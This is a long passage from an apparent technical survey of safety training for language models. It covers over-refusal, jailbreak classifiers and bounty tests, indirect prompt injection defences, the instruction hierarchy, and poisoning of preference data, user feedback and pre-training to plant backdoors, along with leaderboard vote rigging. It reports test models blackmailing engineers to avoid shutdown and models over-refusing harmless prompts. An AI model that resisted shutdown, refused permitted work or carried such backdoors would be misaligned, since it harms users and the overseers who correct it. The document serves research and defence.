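Training only on attacks predictably leads to over-refusal. If every training prompt about poison is harmful, a model can do well in training by refusing any prompt that mentions poison. A model that learns to do this will also refuse a parent who asks which house plants are poisonous.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a public collection of 262,000 prompts and responses. The researchers started with real attempts to get around chatbots' safeguards, taken from WildChat and another public collection of conversations. GPT-4 identified about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics in these attempts, and the researchers sorted them into 5,700 groups. Language models then combined several tactics at a time to disguise new requests.

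The collection crosses harmful and harmless prompts with plain and adversarial ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 direct requests, with refusals | 50,050 requests that sound dangerous or touch on sensitive subjects, with helpful answers |
| Adversarial | 82,728 disguised requests, with refusals | 78,706 requests in the style of a jailbreak, with helpful answers |

For example, one plain harmless prompt is a question about how to eliminate the risk of bacteria in raw sushi. An adversarial harmless prompt is a question about why left-handed people face discrimination, surrounded by coded language and talk of ignoring existing rules.

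To find out whether all four kinds were necessary, the researchers trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples and different parts of WildJailbreak:

| Safety data | Plain harmful requests that worked | Adversarial harmful prompts that worked | Adversarial harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
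| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The version trained only on harmful prompts resisted adversarial attacks best, so a developer who tested only for that would have chosen it. But it refused more than half of the harmless prompts written in the same style as the attacks. XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, would not have revealed this problem. This version refused 10.0% of its questions, which are plainly worded and only sound dangerous, compared with 8.8% for the version trained on all four kinds of prompts.

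The plain-only row shows that training on direct requests teaches a model little about disguised ones. Training only on adversarial prompts carried over better to plain requests, but a fifth of those still worked. The full mix had little effect on general ability, slightly lowering the score on one chat test and raising it on another.

The full mix looks somewhat better in these figures than it is, because the researchers made the test prompts with the same method as the training prompts. On an independent set of jailbreaks written by people, the full-mix model failed 14.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% for the model without safety data. The over-refusal test had only 250 prompts, so the 1.6% represents four refusals.

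The researchers also tried older safety data, including Anthropic's 2022 preference data, using each preferred response as an example to imitate. The resulting model complied with 66.0% of plain harmful requests, more than the model trained with no safety data. They suspect that many preferred responses were better than the alternative but still not good. A developer who takes corrective responses from preference records should therefore check that each one is good, not just that it was preferred.

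The amount of safety data also mattered. Training on just 2,000 examples from WildJailbreak made a large difference, but the model needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts properly.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

A developer can also leave the assistant unchanged and train separate classifiers to guard it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers* to stop people from extracting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the response as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

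As in Constitutional AI, the training data comes from written principles. Here the principles list both permitted and forbidden content. For example, explaining school chemistry is allowed, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A model without safety training wrote prompts for each category, along with harmful and harmless responses. This material was also translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and automatically generated attacks were added. Contractors supplied more harmless prompts. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the principles and generate new data without waiting for people to write attacks.

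#### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten target questions, even when answers needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count.

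However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma's team then built a practical version with more permitted categories and different thresholds. It let through 4.4% of a large set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 86% without classifiers. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million conversations, and computing costs by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, which suggests that the average over all traffic can hide a burden on one group of users.

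The participants never attacked this practical version, so their 4,720 hours aren't evidence about it. A public demonstration in February 2025 came closer to a realistic test. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a guarded model. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. If the test had ended after five days, the result would have looked much like the prototype's.

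An automatic grader showed these attackers whether each answer was detailed enough, an advantage a criminal would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas a company could normally respond to a new attack.

#### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computing power. The earlier classifiers checked prompts and responses separately, so they could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. The new ones classify the whole exchange. The final version also uses a probe, a very small classifier that takes the guarded model's internal calculations as input. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

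Training the probe raises a problem with labels. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to make a judgment after every token. If a harmful exchange begins with a harmless introduction, applying the label to every token would teach the probe to flag harmless introductions. The team therefore gave the token at position t a weight of

w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z_s/τ),

where z_t is the probe's average score over the last few tokens, with higher values meaning more harmful, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Suppose two positions have scores of −3 and 3. With τ at 1, their weights are 0.2% and 99.8%, so the harmless introduction has almost no effect. In a harmless exchange, the same formula concentrates training on the probe's worst false alarms.

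The team had people attack four versions and counted high-risk failures, which it defined as attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions:

| Version | Computing overhead, relative to the earlier system | High-risk failures | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Whole-exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
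| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly uses less computing, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker than it looks. If it failed as often per attempt as the two-stage version, it would average 1.7 failures in 198,000 attempts, and would have one or none nearly half the time. Even at the earlier system's failure rate, there would be one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but attackers often try many small variations on one idea. The rewards and questions also changed between tests.

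No one found a universal jailbreak in the final version during an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Such results depend partly on who is testing. Participants had also found none in the two-stage version, but outside experts later found several, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Instructions hidden in documents and web pages

Developers also train agents to resist indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in the emails or web pages that an agent reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions.

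Google generated varied conversations in which Gemini used tools and had access to private information. Automated attacks then added thousands of hidden instructions that made Gemini leak the information. To get good responses to train on, Google ran the conversations again with a warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private data. It kept only responses that did what the user had asked and ignored the attacker. Because these responses came from the model itself, training on them was less likely to change its normal behaviour. Google also used reinforcement learning, which didn't need these responses.

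The email tool appeared in the training data and the calendar tool didn't, which allowed the team to check whether the lesson carried over. These are the results, using the most effective automated attack in each of the last two rows:

| Test | Attacks that worked on Gemini 2.0 | Attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks replayed, with tools not used in training | 92% | 18% |
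| New attacks on each model, with email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| New attacks on each model, with the calendar | 100% | 94.6% |

The attacks in the first row were designed to beat Gemini 2.0, so that row alone isn't enough to show that training solved most of the problem. An attacker who can test a new defence will look for attacks that still work. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the newer attacks.

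Training stopped some attacks. With the calendar, one method that relies on random-looking text succeeded 98.6% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and never on Gemini 2.5. Across three methods and two tools, the success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but the strongest method was still about half as successful as before with email and almost as successful with the calendar.

Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut the success rate of the strongest calendar attack from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had cut it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which hadn't had the special training, so the warning probably accounts for most of the drop. But the two models differ in other ways too, and the team found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. The warning also has a drawback, since users sometimes want an agent to share private information.

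#### Teaching an order of priority

OpenAI has tried to teach a more general rule, called the instruction hierarchy. When instructions conflict, the model should put the system message first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally anything that a tool returns, such as a web page. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it by narrowing down the acceptable responses one source at a time:

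B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if any response is in both sets, and B_i = B_(i−1) otherwise.

Here C_i is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from source i, B_(i−1) is the set of responses still allowed after applying the more trusted sources, and B_0 contains every possible response. If the system message requires a particular data format and the user asks for an answer in French, the model can satisfy both. If a web page then contains an instruction to answer in English instead, no response satisfies all three, so the model ignores the page's instruction.

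Each training task has a trusted instruction, a slot for a less trusted message, and a program that checks the response. The instruction might be to include the word "kiwi" or never to reveal a PIN. A separate model, the attacker, writes a message that conflicts with the instruction, tests it on the current version of the model in training, and revises it until the attempts run out. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that pass the check. The attacks get harder as the model in training improves, although the attacker is not trained. Nobody has to label the answers, because the trusted instruction determines what counts as correct whatever the attacker writes.

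Some tasks penalise over-refusal. In one, the trusted message includes a password that it labels as not confidential, and the attacker makes a harmless request for it look forbidden. A model that has learned to refuse whenever a password appears will fail this task.

After this training, GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against human attackers who could adapt rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. This last result is encouraging because Guo and colleagues had excluded jailbreaks from the training tasks, reasoning that a program can't judge them objectively.

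The training raised the model's score on over-refusal tasks like those in the training data from 79% to 100%, but its score on a separate over-refusal test went from 91% to 90%. Its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users like its style also dropped. OpenAI describes these losses as slight, but they might matter more to a developer whose product is mainly a chatbot. The model also reached the top of an internal test of hidden instructions, but Google's experience is a reason to treat that result with caution, because the test used a fixed set of attacks.

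The same idea can produce ordinary preference data. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions, each with a program that carries it out. Suppose the system message requires capital letters and the user asks for the words in reverse order. Running both programs produces two responses, and the order of priority determines which one should be preferred, so no annotator has to compare them.

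### Learning the behaviour or learning the test

Training on examples that closely resemble a test can improve a model's score without changing its behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, starting with a test that puts models in fictional ethical dilemmas. Some models had blackmailed engineers in these scenarios to avoid being shut down.

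Training older Claude models directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved their test scores, but not their results in separate audits of their behaviour. Training them to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the models weren't the ones facing temptation in that training. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

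These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's, where training on tasks about PINs and the word "kiwi" improved behaviour in quite different situations. Perhaps OpenAI's tasks all trained a single rule that applies whenever instructions conflict, while a model can handle a familiar kind of dilemma by recognising the story. Neither experiment tests this explanation. A developer who adds a failed test case to the training data can no longer use similar cases to check whether the model has learned the general lesson.

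### What a sound robustness test includes

A developer should test the complete system that users will have, at the thresholds it plans to use. During Anthropic's prototype trial, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let the system send up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. Testing the classifier alone wouldn't have revealed this error.

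Testing the finished system requires new attacks as well as old ones, because the old ones mainly show whether earlier fixes still work. Some of the new attacks should use methods, tools and subjects that were absent from training. The attackers should be new too, because people reuse their favourite tricks. In one comparison of classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues used only attacks from people whose work was not in the training data.

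To show that training helped, the developer has to attack the previous version with the same effort. Redwood randomly assigned each contractor to a classifier every day, without saying which one it was, so differences in skill were unlikely to favour one version. Recording the time and number of attempts lets others judge how hard the attackers tried. An attack that gets a vague hint shouldn't count the same as one that gets complete instructions.

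A result of zero failures needs a margin of error. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 100 tries with a probability of

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

This is a serious weakness if attackers can easily retry, as they usually can with a chatbot. They can do the same with an agent that handles thousands of emails a day.

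A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score for robustness, so every report of robustness should also give the refusal rate on ordinary traffic and on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, along with results on general ability.

Finally, the grading itself needs to be checked. Many of the highest-scoring attacks on Anthropic's prototype exploited the automated grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to match enough of its criteria. In the public demonstration, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Wan and colleagues suggest reporting comparisons between models under more than one judge, since a difference that appears with only one judge may come from that judge rather than the models. They also recommend stating what the human labellers know about the subject, because a labeller who can't tell whether a piece of code would work can't judge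 whether the attack succeeded.

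## Deliberate poisoning and manipulation of feedback

An annotator who makes honest mistakes spreads them across many kinds of comparison. Someone who wants to change how a model behaves can put wrong labels where they have the most effect, which researchers call poisoning. The damage one party can do depends on which parts of the record it controls:

| Source of the data | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
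|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who only judges | None | None | Their own |
| Annotator who also writes prompts | Their own | None, unless they may edit | Their own |
| Vendor | Those its staff write | Those its staff write or edit | All that it delivers |
| User of a product | Their own | None, because the model writes them | Their own ratings |
| Publisher of a public dataset | All | All | All |

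If a developer takes only the prompts from a public dataset and collects new responses and labels, the dataset's publisher loses most of its influence. A vendor is harder to guard against, because it supplies many annotators at once and often runs the checks on them.

### Backdoors through preference labels

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a hostile annotator in Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data. The annotator wanted to plant a backdoor that would make the model comply with any harmful request containing a secret word. The researchers corrupted a random share of the comparisons and trained reward models on the result. These are the figures for a reward model with 7 billion parameters:

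| Comparisons corrupted | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy when the prompt contains the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (about 210) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% (about 1,700) | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% (about 2,100) | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% (about 4,250) | 74.1% | 27.2% |

An accuracy below 50% means the reward model usually scores the harmful response higher, so poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt it. The backdoor appeared in the final policy only when 5% of the data was poisoned, ten times as much. At 4%, the policy still refused harmful requests that included the secret word.

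The two figures differ because the attacker does not directly control the reinforcement learning stage, where the policy has to produce a harmful response by chance before it can be rewarded for one. More corrupted prompts give it more chances to do so and make the reward model favour harmful responses by a wider margin. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF's tolerance of ordinary disagreement between annotators also contributes to the difference. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) similarly notes that preference labels affect a policy less directly and less predictably than numerical rewards do.

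The attack also worked at 3%, below the 5% threshold, when the policy trained for two passes instead of one or when the attacker corrupted only prompts about murder. The murder backdoor seldom worked on other subjects, though. The experiment assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the same prompts in both stages, which made the attack easier.

A similar gap appears with DPO. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers corrupted 10% of the preference pairs. After training, two small models gave the attacker's preferred response a higher probability than the alternative in about 99% of cases, up from less than 7%. Yet they produced such responses much less often on new prompts, possibly because a response can become a million times more likely than the alternative and still be too unlikely to appear.

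### A competition to find the backdoors

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that tested whether people could find such a backdoor in a finished model. The organisers planted a different secret phrase in each of five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For each copy, entrants had to find a short string that made its responses as harmful as possible, as measured by a reward model trained on clean data.

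The combined score for the five models was 12.0 with no added text and −37.7 with the planted phrases, where lower means more harmful. Of the 12 valid entries, the best scored −33.4, the second −29.7 and the third −20.4. The two weakest had almost no effect. The second-place entry recovered one phrase exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark, although each position in the string had about 32,000 possible tokens.

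### Poisoning through user feedback

Companies train models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from many users, and a single user may be able to use those ratings to teach a model false information. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Hypnosis* with a simulated attacker who could only send prompts and rate the model's responses. They trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them hostile, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The model then chose a false description of an imaginary animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5% before training. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

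The attack was much weaker when the researchers asked open questions about the false claims. The model went back to its original answers even after training on 5,000 ratings, 40% of them hostile. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were hostile, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Changing the model's habits was easier than teaching it false facts. After only 200 hostile ratings, it left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming questions.

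With DPO, the false claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. This is a smaller effect than Hillel and colleagues' main result, though they call the two comparable. They couldn't test the safeguards that companies apply to ratings before training on them.

### Whether more data dilutes the poison

In a test with fake financial news, the number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. After training on 100 hostile ratings mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34%.

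Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in pre-training. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included a few documents meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned chat models on demonstrations, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

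These experiments didn't use preference data. In pre-training and in training on demonstrations, the model imitates the poisoned text directly, which it doesn't do with a preference label. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive realistic post-training, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened such a backdoor.

The evidence conflicts on whether the number or the proportion of corrupted examples matters in preference data. Hillel and colleagues' result suggests that the number does. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the proportion does, because two passes over data with 3% corrupted left a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%. But the second pass repeated the same prompts rather than adding new ones, and they didn't vary the amount of clean data separately. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip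 Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds records to a preference dataset may need a large number of them.

Whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples matters most for large projects. If an attacker needs 5% of the data, poisoning Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would mean corrupting about 71,000 of them. If only the number matters, the roughly 2,100 that sufficed for Rando and Tramèr might be enough, which is 0.15% of Meta's data.

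When a program checks a model's answers and assigns the reward, there are no preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) therefore calls this kind of training essentially robust to preference poisoning. However, the tasks still have to be written or collected, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data in the task set was enough to plant a backdoor that bypasses a model's safety training.

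### Votes on public leaderboards

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. It publishes part of this data and gives developers data from comparisons involving their own models, so a vote can later become a preference label.

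Leaderboards keep models anonymous during voting to stop people from supporting a favourite, but models have recognisable styles. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that simple software could identify a chosen model's responses with more than 95% accuracy. In a simulation based on real voting records, moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127, and the attacker had to enter about 206,000 prompts to cast them, because most pairs didn't include that model.

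An attacker who ignores those other pairs wastes votes, because the site fits all its scores together and a vote between two models can also change the rank of a third. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack that used this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. In their simulation, 20,000 dishonest votes raised a model by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 when the attacker concentrated on the target's own comparisons. Both teams worked offline, and Arena said in the first paper that it knew of no real attempts.

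Close rankings are fragile even without an attacker. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research in which removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. Training is less sensitive to individual votes. A thousand dishonest votes would be 0.06% of the 1.7 million in the simulations. They would probably have little effect on a reward model trained on all the votes, unless they all reinforced the same narrow behavior, as in a backdoor attack.

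#### The 2025 dispute over Arena

A company can also gain from public votes even when every voter is honest. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in Arena that it had customised to appeal to voters. The standard version did significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. Arena changed its rules and said, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

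Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena of favouring large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions before releasing Llama 4, and argued that developers who publish only their best result benefit from luck. If 27 identical models each receive a score with a typical random error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average.

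LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar figure, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and adds that new votes after release erase the advantage. It also says that any developer may test several versions, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. This answers the complaint about luck fairly well. But private testing also shows a developer which style voters like, and new votes don't remove that benefit. LMArena thinks it is good that developers can find their best models this way.

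The two sides also disagreed about who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Most of this difference arises because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.5%.

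To show how useful Arena data is, the researchers raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that an AI judge scores this test, so the result doesn't show a gain with human voters. That's a fair objection to the size of the effect, but The Decoder reports that the model did slightly worse on outside tests, which suggests it had learned what does well on Arena more than how to give better answers.

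Arena promised to mark some scores as provisional. If a developer has tested more than 10 versions at once, the label stays until the released model has 2,000 new votes.

### Defences and their limits

#### Records and caps

A developer that records who supplied each label can see how much of its data depends on each person and remove all of one person's work if it finds a problem. About 20 workers supplied 80% of Anthropic's data, an average of 4% each. Rando and Tramèr needed to poison 5% of the training data to plant a backdoor in the final policy, so one Anthropic worker who supplied a quarter more than the group's average could have provided enough poisoned data alone. Corrupting the reward model took 0.5%, an eighth of the average worker's share. About 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3, and if that many contributed equally, an attacker would need 320 of them to reach 5%.

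Keeping every contributor below 0.5% of the data requires more than 200 annotators, which rules out the small, practised team that some developers prefer. A percentage may also be the wrong kind of limit, because 0.5% of 1.4 million comparisons is still about 7,000. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the dataset, the cap should be a fixed number of records per contributor.

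Caps on users fail if one person can open many accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates the cost of an attack as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector,

where N is the number of actions, m is the limit per account, and the last term is the one-off cost of software that recognises the target model, about $440. With no limit and free voting, that is almost the whole cost. A limit of 50 prompts per account would force the attacker who needed 206,000 prompts to open 4,120 accounts. Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, though it may change how honest people use the site.

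#### Overlap and trusted data

Having several people judge each comparison limits what one hostile annotator can do, but the other annotators' honest mistakes help the attacker. Suppose one of three annotators is hostile and each of the others is right 75% of the time. The hostile annotator is in the majority whenever at least one of the others is wrong, which happens in 1 − 0.75², or 44%, of cases. Using several annotators also gives no protection if a hostile vendor employs all of them.

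Testing the reward model on trusted, held-out labels can reveal general damage, but it misses a backdoor. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74% even with 10% of the data corrupted, because those prompts didn't contain the secret word.

Trusted data is more useful for checking annotators than for checking individual labels. Suppose a reward model trained on it agrees with 73% of honest labels, and someone has reversed 5% of a set of 42,500 labels. The model will disagree with about 1,550 reversed labels and 10,900 honest ones, so discarding every disagreement would mostly remove honest work. But if the disagreements are grouped by annotator, someone who reverses every label has a disagreement rate of 73%, compared with 27% for honest annotators. Someone who reverses one label in eight has a rate of about 33% and could pass for a careless worker.

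#### Outlier detection

Min and colleagues measured how well such checks work on votes. Suspending people who kept making the same choice removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. A statistical test for unusual voting caught more sophisticated attacks. But when the attacker made about 20% of their votes look normal, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results only cut the gain from about 10 places to 6 or 7, even at the strictest setting. Such a filter also discards honest votes for a weaker model that happened to give the better answer.

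Developers can also adapt the training method. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of labels that were reversed maliciously or accidentally.

#### Searching the finished model

The backdoor competition shows that a search after training can succeed, but its conditions made the search easier. The organisers corrupted 25% of the data to make the backdoors strong, five times the share Rando and Tramèr needed. Entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, and a month before the deadline the organisers revealed that the phrases contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The two best teams also compared the five models to see which tokens training had changed most. A developer usually has only one model and doesn't know whether it has a backdoor.

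Even a successful search may miss the planted phrase. For one model, the winning team's string produced more harmful responses than the real backdoor did and shared no tokens with it. A developer who trained the model to resist that string could leave the backdoor in place.
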